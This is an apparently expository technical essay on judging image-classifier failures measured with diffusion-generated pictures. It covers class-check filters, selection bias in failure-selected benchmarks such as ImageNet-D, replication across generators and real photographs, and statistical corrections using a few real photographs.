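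Before using a detector, a tester should measure its false alarm rate on real photographs of unusual content, such as those in ObjectNet, as well as on ordinary ones. If the detector flags 25% of the unusual photographs and 5% of the ordinary ones, it is filtering out unusual content even where there are no generation artefacts.

### Checking that the picture still shows its class

Class checks look for out-of-class images. For CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic class check that combines four tests, each based on the similarity between two lists of features.

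Two tests compare CLIP's features for the picture with its features for a description, using their cosine similarity (1 means the same direction):

s_text = cos(CLIP(picture), CLIP("A picture of a fox"))

A second description includes the shift, as in "A picture of a fox in heavy snow". The other two tests compare the shifted picture with the plain one from the same series:

s_image = cos(F(plain picture), F(shifted picture))

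Here F stands for the image features, which come from CLIP in one test and from DINOv2, a network trained only on images, in the other. The program discards a picture if at least two of the four similarities are too low. Dünkel and colleagues deliberately avoided networks trained on ImageNet, because these might bias the filter towards pictures that are easy for ImageNet classifiers.

On pictures with human labels, the filter removed 88% of the out-of-class images (its true positive rate) and 12% of the valid ones (its false positive rate). A filter based on CLIP's text similarity alone removed 90% and 36%. In a set of 1,000 pictures of which 100 are out of class, the two filters would have these effects:

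| | Combined filter | CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-class images removed | 88 | 90 |
| Out-of-class images left | 12 | 10 |
| Valid images lost | 108 | 324 |
| Valid images left | 792 | 576 |
| Share of remaining images that are out of class | 1.5% | 1.7% |

CLIP alone removes two more bad pictures but three times as many good ones, so bad pictures make up a slightly larger share of the smaller set that remains.

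### How filtering shrinks the measured drop

Losing valid pictures at random would only make the results less precise. But a filter tends to lose difficult pictures, because a fox half hidden by snow also resembles the words "a picture of a fox" less closely. The effect on the failure rate follows from Bayes' rule:

P(failure | kept) = P(failure) · P(kept | failure) / P(kept)

If the filter keeps failures less often than other images, the measured failure rate is too low. To see how large the error can be, suppose that 500 of the 900 valid images are easy and the classifier fails on 10% of them, while the other 400 are hard and it fails on 50%. It also fails on all out-of-class images and on 10% of plain images without snow. In the worst case, every valid image the filter removes is a hard one.

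| Snowy pictures in the test | Failure rate | Apparent effect of snow |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 35% | 25 points |
| The 900 valid ones | 28% | 18 points |
| Those that the combined filter keeps | 26% | 16 points |
| Those that CLIP alone keeps | 17% | 7 points |

Filtering with CLIP alone gives an estimate further from the true effect of 18 points than using no filter, so a tester can't assume a stricter filter gives a more accurate result.

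Dünkel and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing their filter with human judgement. They generated 24,000 pictures with varying amounts of snow or cartoon style, then removed those whose plain version was already misclassified or a poor match for its class name, which left about 18,000. To save labour, they accepted pictures without human review if they matched the class name well and if DINOv2 and at least one of three other classifiers labelled them correctly. Two people labelled each of the remaining 2,700, with instructions to judge whether the picture showed the class, not whether it looked realistic. A recognisable fox with strange fur would therefore count as valid.

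ResNet-50's accuracy fell about as much on the pictures that the combined filter kept as on those that people accepted. It fell less on the pictures that CLIP alone kept, and was much lower without a filter. This is direct evidence that the choice of class check changes a classifier's measured failure rate.

The labels used in this comparison cover only two of the benchmark's 14 shifts, and Dünkel and colleagues also used them to choose the filter, so its error rates may be higher on other pictures. A separate check of 300 pictures from the finished benchmark found only three out-of-class images. This is reassuring about the pictures that remain, but it doesn't measure how many valid ones the filter removed.

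The benchmark also keeps a series only if all six of its pictures pass. If the filter wrongly rejects 12% of pictures, the benchmark loses 12% of the valid series when the errors cluster in the same series, but 54% when they are independent. The image-similarity tests add another bias because they reject pictures that differ greatly from the plain version, as pictures with a strong shift are supposed to.

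None of this measures how removing visible or invisible artefacts affects the failure rate. To measure that, a tester would compare the failure rate before filtering by artefact score, after filtering, and after randomly removing as many pictures from each class as the filter did. Applying the same filter to real photographs would show how much of any improvement comes from removing difficult content.

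### Checking that only the requested part changed

If the test image is an edited photograph, the tester can compare it with the original to look for changes other than the intended one. Vision-language models have done this poorly. In the study by Yosef and colleagues, people listed an average of six differences between the original and edited pictures, while the models listed between one and three. The best models found only 12% of the differences that people had listed, and more than half of the differences they reported did not match any on people's lists.

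Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, measure the location of the changes instead. Their system edits something that a vision-language model has cited as a reason for its answer, such as the strings of a racket, and asks the question again. Before using the edited picture, it outlines the target object and aligns the two versions, so that a slight movement of the whole scene doesn't count as a change. It then calculates the share of changed pixels inside and outside the outline:

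r_in = changed pixels inside / all pixels inside

r_out = changed pixels outside / all pixels outside

An edit passes if r_in is above 10% and r_out is below 30%. The system retries each failed edit once, which fixes about 20% of them, and excludes the rest from the results.

On 128 edits, the automatic check agreed with one human judge 90% of the time and with another 95% of the time. The judges agreed with each other 87% of the time. These figures are high partly because the judges accepted most of the edits, at least 100 and 112 respectively. A check that passed every edit would therefore have agreed with them at least 78% and 88% of the time.

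The check also allows large changes to the background. If the dogs fill 30% of a dog-sled picture, up to 30% of the remaining area may change, which is 21% of the whole picture. A sled that covers 15% of the picture could disappear and the edit would still pass. A tester can reduce this risk by outlining the sled separately and setting a much lower limit for changes there. Faint traces from the autoencoder may stay below the threshold for a changed pixel, so the check can't rule them out.

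Edits that fail the check are probably not a random sample. Replacing a dog team is harder than changing a harness's colour, so more of the breed edits may be discarded, especially in cluttered scenes. Ding and colleagues use the check to test vision-language models, but the same selection would affect an image classifier's results. Reporting the share of pictures discarded for each type of edit would show whether the surviving schnauzer pictures come mainly from the simplest photographs.

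## Does the failure recur on fresh images, other generators and real photographs?

The filters in the previous section remove pictures that look too damaged to use. Some testers also keep only the pictures that classifiers get wrong. This makes a test harder, but it also selects for any artefacts that cause mistakes. The usual remedy is to check whether a failure recurs on new pictures from the same generator, on pictures from other generators and on real photographs.

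### Test sets selected by failure

ImageNet-D is a benchmark of generated images that show objects in odd places and materials. Zhang and colleagues generated the initial pool with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and CLIP recognised 94% to 96% of it. ResNet-101 scored 12.64% on the images that four other models had all got wrong and that people had then checked, compared with 67.66% on ImageNet photographs.

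Suppose that 2% of 10,000 generated pictures carry a damaging artefact, and that all four models fail on half of those pictures and on 1% of the others. Selecting the pictures on which all four models fail would then give 198 pictures, of which 100 carry the artefact.

| | Pictures in the pool | Pictures that fool all four models | Share of the selected set |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a damaging artefact | 200 | 100 | 51% |
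| Without one | 9,800 | 98 | 49% |

The share of selected pictures that carry the artefact follows from Bayes' rule:

share = p · a / [p · a + (1 − p) · b]

p is the share of the pool with the artefact, a is the chance that such a picture fools all four models, and b is the same chance for the other pictures. The artefact appears in 2% of the pool but 51% of the selected pictures, because a picture with it is 50 times as likely to be selected. A tester checking 100 random pictures from the pool would expect to find only two with the artefact, and could easily dismiss the problem.

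Nobody has measured the corresponding share in ImageNet-D. But one of the four models was the same version of CLIP that recognised 94% to 96% of the pool, so at most about one picture in 16 could pass the selection. Even a rare artefact could account for many of the pictures that did. Three of the four models were versions of CLIP and the fourth was a ResNet-50, so they were also less varied than four unrelated models would be.

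Zhang and colleagues ran a useful control by applying the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

The selected photographs were even harder than the selected generated pictures, so selection alone can produce very low scores. The control doesn't show how many of the failures in ImageNet-D come from artefacts, and many of the selected photographs may have wrong labels, since selection concentrates those too. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 also had an easier task than CLIP. They chose between only two labels, the right one and the wrong one that CLIP rated highest, so LLaVA's score on ImageNet-D is no better than guessing.

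In the human check, ten workers judged whether they could recognise the object in each picture and whether it could be used as the thing it was meant to be. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed hidden test questions. But the recognition question included a warning to expect rare backgrounds, materials, textures and styles, so workers had reason to accept even a visible artefact, such as oddly smooth metal on a ladle. In the invented example, if the workers reject 20 of the 100 artefact pictures and none of the others, artefacts still account for 80 of the remaining 178, or 45%.

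### Failures that transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues tested the selected pictures on three models that took no part in the selection. As they raised the number of selecting models from one to eight, the accuracy of these three models kept falling, though more slowly after the fourth selecting model. They conclude that the benchmark reveals common failures in vision models.

Several models may fail on the same picture because of an artefact rather than a semantic weakness. Models trained on similar photographs may all rely on snow to recognise a dog sled, but they may also all rely on fine texture that the generator has smoothed away. Testing with more models can even increase the proportion of artefact pictures among the failures. If a fifth model fails on 90 of the 100 artefact pictures in the example and on 59 of the other 98, and the tester keeps only those failures, the proportion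 rises from 51% to 60%.

A failure that transfers to other models is not an accident of one network's training. Wiles and colleagues collected 12,332 generated pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a second ResNet-50, trained from different random weights, misclassified 78% of them. Larger models pretrained on a much bigger set of photographs misclassified between 39% and 53%. However, all these models would also appear to misclassify a picture whose label was wrong, so transfer doesn't rule out labelling errors.

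A failure that does not transfer to another classifier can help show whether the images match their labels. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023), Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a small orange minivan seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. The older network VGG16 labelled 25% of the pictures "snowplow", while ConvNeXt-B did so for only 1%. Metzen and colleagues reason that the pictures must show minivans, since ConvNeXt-B recognised them. This is a fair argument that the images belong to the intended class, but a weaker one that artefacts did not cause the failure, because VGG16 may react more strongly to the generator's traces than ConvNeXt-B does.

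Zhang and colleagues also used ImageNet-D to test versions of ResNet-50 trained in ways that made them more resistant to noise, blur and similar corruptions. The most resistant version cut a standard measure of corruption errors from 82 to 70, yet it scored 9.4% on ImageNet-D, slightly below the ordinary version's 10.2%. If the generator's traces harmed ResNet-50 in the same way as noise or blur, this training should have helped. The result therefore makes a simple loss of sharpness less likely as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out traces that differ from these corruptions.

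### Fresh images from the same generator

Wiles and colleagues test a classifier's suspected failures on new pictures rather than the ones that first revealed them. They generate pictures of a class with Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, and collect those the classifier gets wrong. A captioning model describes these pictures, and Imagen generates new ones from the descriptions. A description counts as a discovery only if the classifier fails more often on its new pictures than on pictures generated from the plain class name.

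They counted only serious mistakes, for which the right label was missing from ResNet-50's top three answers.

| Prompt | All failures | Failures with one particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Fly | 0.48% | 0.0014% (bee) |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | 0.72% (bee) |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | 0.00047% (chainlink fence) |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | 1.73% (chainlink fence) |

Wiles and colleagues had to generate 1.4 million pictures of flies without the flower to find 20 that ResNet-50 mistook for bees, but only about 2,800 with the flower. They later repeated the measurement ten times with a looser definition of failure. ResNet-50 labelled an average of 0.58% of the flies on flowers as bees, and none of the flies without flowers.

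Fresh pictures are especially important when a search tries many descriptions. Metzen and colleagues combined viewpoints, sizes, colours, weather and backgrounds into 18,720 possible descriptions of a minivan and tested 1,230 of them with 16 pictures each. If a classifier failed on 10% of the pictures for every description, about four of the 1,230 descriptions would still show at least six failures in 16 by chance. Metzen and colleagues reduce this risk by ranking descriptions by the median picture, so a few bad pictures can't put a description at the top. A larger sample then gives a better estimate of the failure rate. The vision transformer ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures of the orange minivan in the snowy forest as snowplows.

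ViT-B/16 consistently recognised the minivan when only one property changed, such as the colour or the background. All these pictures came from the same generator, so a trace left equally in every picture can't explain the failure by itself. The trace could still contribute if the unusual combination of properties had already reduced the margin by which "minivan" outscored the other labels.

If a failure recurs on fresh images, that rules out a one-off cause such as a malformed leg or an unlucky starting noise. But a generator can make the same error each time it receives the same prompt. Asked for a fly on a flower, Imagen might draw the fly with a furry, striped body, or sometimes draw a bee instead. In a check by Wiles and colleagues, it drew the wrong object for 1.45% of unambiguous prompts. That is an average over many classes, but it is twice the rate at which ResNet-50 mistook flies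 on flowers for bees. Someone would have to look at the images ResNet-50 labelled as bees to be sure that they showed flies.

Recurrence confirms that a description predicts failures, but not that it identifies the cause. For Persian cats, the automatic search found that a green background raised the failure rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. When Wiles and colleagues put the cats in snow, the rate was 8.15%. The green background may have mattered only because it placed the cat outdoors, a setting ResNet-50 tended to associate with wild animals.

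### Other generators

Wiles and colleagues tried the same prompts on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, with 30 images per prompt, to check that Imagen's artefacts weren't causing the failures.

| | Fly | Fly on a flower | Crayfish | Crayfish in a net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2: right answers | 18 | 14 | 29 | 21 |
| DALL·E 2: labelled "bee" or "chainlink fence" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Stable Diffusion: failures | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |

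They conclude that the failures generalise across generators, but the evidence is uneven. A difference as large as nine bees against none would arise by chance only about once in 500 such comparisons, and the rise from 4 to 16 failures on crayfish is about as unlikely. But Stable Diffusion's flies produced only one extra failure on flowers, which is no evidence either way. DALL·E 2's plain flies were also much harder for ResNet-50 than Stable Diffusion's, although the subject was the same.

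A failure that recurs across generators is less likely to be a generation artefact if the generators have little in common. Stable Diffusion uses an autoencoder to decode a latent into an image, while Imagen and DALL·E 2 produce pixels directly. A failure on crayfish in nets that appears with all three is therefore unlikely to come from an autoencoder. Repeating a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 is much less informative, because their autoencoders are closely related. However, all these systems remove noise step by step and learn from captioned pictures from the web, so they may share traces from the denoiser and errors in how they depict objects.

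Different generators could add the same unrequested content, such as blue crayfish. Wiles and colleagues cite an estimate that one crayfish in 10,000 is blue, but 9 of 100 pictures they requested without naming a colour showed a blue one. If blue crayfish are overrepresented on the web, other generators may draw too many as well. A classifier that fails on blue crayfish would then fail on images from several generators. It would also fail on photographs of real blue crayfish, though this would hardly matter in practice. The tester might wrongly attribute the failures to the net.

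Disagreement between generators is ambiguous too, because the second generator may render the requested content badly. Metzen and colleagues tested this with a known weakness. They turned CLIP into a classifier of cars and trucks and altered its decision rule so that it tended to mistake cars of a certain type and colour, against a certain background, for trucks. They then checked how high this combination ranked among 100 candidates with different versions of Stable Diffusion.

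Images from version 1.5 revealed the planted weakness far more reliably than images from two releases of the newer version 2. In version 2's images, the car's colour leaked into the background or covered only part of the car. A tester who found the weakness with version 1.5 and tried to replicate it with version 2 could have wrongly dismissed it. Poor image quality mattered less, since version 1.5 still worked well with only five denoising steps, which visibly degraded the images. This suggests that a test can detect a strong semantic weakness despite artefacts, at least in a classifier built on CLIP.

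### Real photographs

Wiles and colleagues also used Google Image Search to find 30 photographs each of flies, flies on flowers, crayfish and crayfish in nets. ResNet-50 labelled two of the flies on flowers as bees, but none of the plain flies. It labelled four of the crayfish in nets as chainlink fences, but none of the plain crayfish. Both differences are in the predicted direction, but chance would often produce two mistakes against none. The result for nets is more suggestive, though four mistakes are still few.

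They then downloaded the first 100 search results for each of 36 other failures and tested five ResNet-50s on these images. The predicted mistake appeared for only six of the 36, including the following four.

| Description and wrong label | Generated pictures | Photographs found with the plain query | Photographs found with the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, flying: "hummingbird" | 7.35% | 1.1% | 10.3% |
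| Orange and white chameleon, holding a stick: "agama" | 1.01% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| Lighthouse on a small island: "submarine" | 12.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Lighter with a flame: "candle" | 41.67% | 0.7% | 2.6% |

The robin mistake replicates convincingly, with similar rates on generated pictures and photographs. The lighter mistake also becomes more common when the description is added, but it is 16 times as frequent on generated pictures as on photographs. Testing five networks does little to reduce the effect of chance in which photographs the search returned, because all five were tested on the same ones.

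For the other 30 failures, the predicted mistake never occurred on photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest there were too few photographs to reveal it. This is plausible for a floating banana, which ResNet-50 mistook for a toucan in 0.05% of generated pictures, but not for a white, fluffy feather boa, which it labelled as a Maltese dog in 42%. Even if the true rate on photographs were only 5%, the chance of seeing no such mistake in 100 photographs would be 0.6%. The search may have returned different kinds of boa, the generator may have drawn something that looks like a dog, or an artefact may have caused the mistake. Checking whether the photographs match the description would be a good start.

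Failure rates on generated pictures can also be too low. On ImageNet's test photographs, ResNet-50 failed on 8% of flies, 16% of Persian cats and 18% of crayfish, but it failed on less than 1% of each class in Imagen's plain pictures. Wiles and colleagues suspect that Imagen draws more typical examples. Replication on photographs is therefore better for confirming that a description raises a classifier's failure rate than for confirming by how much.

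Metzen and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, for photographs matching their orange minivan. They used CLIP to find the closest images and then filtered these by hand, which left 16. VGG16 and ResNet-50 each labelled eight of the 16 as snowplows, and ConvNeXt-B labelled six as snowplows.

This result supports the idea that real photographs with this content cause the mistake, but it conflicts with the differences between models found on generated pictures. ConvNeXt-B made the mistake on 1% of the generated pictures and 38% of the photographs. With only sixteen photographs, the second figure is very imprecise (95% confidence interval about 15% to 65%), but even the lower end is far above 1%. The photographs may have been harder in other ways, or generated minivans may be unusually easy for ConvNeXt-B to classify. Metzen and colleagues do not report a failure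 rate for photographs of minivans in ordinary settings, so it is unclear how much the snow, colour and viewpoint added.

Photographs found through a web search can also share the confound in the generated pictures. When Vendrow and colleagues searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates were empty, as in Stable Diffusion's pictures. Suppose a tester had seen ResNet-50 fail on generated pictures of plates in the grass, then checked the result with photographs from a web search. If those plates were also empty, the failure would have recurred, and the tester would have blamed the grass with more confidence. Vendrow and colleagues avoided this problem by staging their own photographs of full and empty plates.

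Staging photographs to match the synthetic pictures gives a still closer comparison. *BYO-Eval* (2025), a test of multimodal language models, recreated synthetic chess scenes on a real board and photographed them, with ten scenes for each number of pieces from one to eight. Most models gave closely matching answers when asked to count the pieces in the synthetic and real versions. Chess pieces are easy to arrange, and the synthetic scenes don't contain the traces of a diffusion model, so the study is mainly useful as an example of the method. A tester could apply the same method to diffusion pictures of a plate or a backpack by staging matching photographs and checking whether the model's answers change.

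### Generated and real bad weather

Dünkel and colleagues compared generated weather with OOD-CV, a set of photographs of ten classes of object under unusual conditions. They trained a ResNet-50 on its 8,627 training photographs and tested it on its weather photographs and on generated pictures of the same classes.

ResNet-50 correctly classified about 95% of the generated images up to a shift strength of 1.5. Its accuracy began to fall at 2.0, most steeply for fog. It was much less accurate on the photographs.

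| Weather | Photographs | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 273 | 70.3% |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2% |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5% |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7% |

Artefacts that harm recognition can't explain this gap, because they would lower accuracy on the generated pictures. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the photographs are harder for other reasons, such as noise and objects that are partly hidden or cut off by the frame.

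The generated weather may also have been too mild. In the main benchmark's user study, people could clearly identify the shift in 49% of pictures at strength 1.5 and in 76% at 2.0. If the weather pictures were similar, many of the pictures behind the 95% figure showed little bad weather. The objects may also have been unusually easy to recognise, as they often are in generated pictures.

A tester would also need fair-weather photographs with the same quality, framing and object sizes as the bad-weather ones to separate these explanations. If ResNet-50 scored 72% on those, bad weather would lower accuracy by only a few points, and most of the gap would come from the other difficulties. If it scored 95%, real weather would lower accuracy much more than generated weather does. The fog figure is especially uncertain because its standard error is about 10 points.

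### Training on the generated pictures

If generated pictures reveal real weaknesses, training on them should help with real images. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, rose from 27.34% to 37.57%, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell from 80.15% to 78.11%.

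ImageNet-R predates the diffusion models behind these pictures, so a network could not have gained ten points on it just by learning to tolerate the artefacts those models leave. The generated styles must have taught the network something useful about real drawings and paintings. This supports the claim that the synthetic benchmark's content is partly realistic. It does not show that a given failure on that benchmark came from the content, because a picture can contain both a useful cartoon style and a harmful artefact. A comparison with a network that received only plain generated pictures would show how much of the gain came from the styles, but Dünkel and colleagues do not report one.

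In a better-controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 further on ImageNet plus 111,098 extra images, which were either more ImageNet photographs or generated images that the selecting models had classified correctly.

| Extra training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7% | 21.5% | 8.6% |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
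| Generated pictures | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

Training on the generated pictures rather than extra photographs raised accuracy by 17.5 points on ImageNet-D but by only 1.3 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs also show objects in unusual settings. Most of the gain therefore did not carry over to these photographs. The network may have learned to cope with Stable Diffusion's traces, or become familiar with how it draws each object and background. ObjectNet also includes odd viewpoints that the generated pictures may not have covered, so the small gain there may understate how much real content the network learned.

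The comparison suggests a test for the dog-sled failure. A tester could train one copy of ResNet-50 on generated schnauzer teams and another on generated husky teams, then test both on generated schnauzer teams. If the husky pictures improve accuracy nearly as much as the schnauzer pictures, the network has probably adapted to the generator, and the original failure probably had little to do with the breed.

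### Correcting the estimate with a few photographs

A tester with a few dozen suitable photographs can use them to correct a failure rate measured on generated pictures. The idea comes from prediction-powered inference, which in its standard form uses a small set of trusted data to correct an estimate from a large set of machine predictions (Tan and Zrnic, 2026, *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*).

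For image tests, the tester could caption each of n photographs and generate a counterpart from the caption. With f = 1 for a failure and f = 0 for a right answer, the corrected failure rate is:

F = (average of f over N generated pictures) + (1/n) · Σ [f(photograph i) − f(counterpart i)]

Suppose ResNet-50 fails on 40% of 1,000 generated pictures of schnauzer teams. It also fails on 14 of 50 real photographs (28%) and on 21 of their 50 generated counterparts (42%). The failure rate is 14 percentage points lower on the real photographs, so the estimate falls from 40% to 26%. This correction covers artefacts, wrong labels and differences in difficulty together, and the tester doesn't need to know how much each contributed.

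How much the generated pictures improve the estimate depends on how closely ResNet-50's failures on them match its failures on the paired photographs. The 50 photographs alone give a failure rate of 28% with a standard error of 6.3 points. If ResNet-50 fails on the generated counterparts of all 14 photographs it missed, plus seven others, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 5.1 points. If it fails on only 11 of those 14, plus ten others, the standard error is 7.1 points, and the tester would do better to use the photographs alone. Without pairs, the correction replaces the failure rate on generated pictures with the rate on photographs, so the generated pictures add no information.

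The large set must also resemble the counterparts. If the tester used a different prompt style or a stricter filter to make the 1,000 pictures, the correction may not apply to the counterparts.

Related methods adjust a classifier's prediction sets, the lists of possible labels that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. With fewer than 19 photographs, the standard method can guarantee a 95% target only by listing every label. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* uses the photographs to align the scores of real and generated pictures, and it gives useful results with as few as 15 photographs. Unlike simply mixing the two kinds of picture, it also guarantees a minimum success rate however bad the generated pictures are.

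In an experiment in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025), prediction sets based only on photographs contained 30 labels for every class. Adding generated pictures reduced the average to 3.8 labels for the American robin and 6.2 for the admiral. The method's guarantees apply to the sets and don't estimate how often a classifier's first answer is wrong.

### When no photograph exists

Tan and Zrnic address the case in which the tester has no real data at all for the question of interest. Their method learns how wrong synthetic data tend to be from related tasks for which real data exist. For schnauzer teams, these tasks could be other combinations of breed and activity. For each one, the tester measures the gap between the failure rates on photographs and on generated pictures. In its simplest form, the method then widens the interval for the new task by a large but plausible gap, Δ:

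[L − Δ, U + Δ]

Here L and U are the ends of the ordinary confidence interval from the generated pictures. In the example, a 40% failure rate in 1,000 pictures gives a 95% interval from 37% to 43%. If the tester has 20 related tasks and the gap is at most 15 points in 19 of them, widening the interval by 15 points at each end gives 22% to 58%. This interval should contain the true rate at least 85% of the time if the gaps are known accurately. The full method allows for uncertainty in the gaps and accounts for their direction, so the interval can shift if generated pictures are usually too easy or too hard.

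This guarantee requires task exchangeability, meaning that the new task is statistically no different from the related ones. Tan and Zrnic tested the method on opinion surveys answered by language models, where intervals that treated the synthetic answers as real were badly wrong and the widened ones were reliable. For images, the assumption is doubtful when real photographs are scarce, which is when testers most need it. If nobody can find a photograph of a schnauzer team, the generator probably learned from few or none, and may draw it worse than the combinations used to measure the gap. Tan and Zrnic extend the method to tasks that are not fully exchangeable, with a guarantee that weakens as the mismatch grows, but the tester still has to judge how large the mismatch is.

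Photographs of related scenes can test parts of the explanation. If ResNet-50 relies on huskies to recognise a dog sled, it should also have trouble with photographs of sleds pulled by other uncommon breeds, or sleds whose dogs are out of the frame. If it recognises the sled in all of these, the explanation loses much of its support, even though none of them shows a schnauzer.

Until such photographs exist, the tester can report that ResNet-50 misses the sled more often behind generated schnauzers than behind generated huskies, and name the generators that produced this result. To make a prediction about real schnauzer teams, the tester must also assume that the generators draw both breeds equally well in the respects that affect ResNet-50's predictions, and should state that assumption alongside the failure rate.
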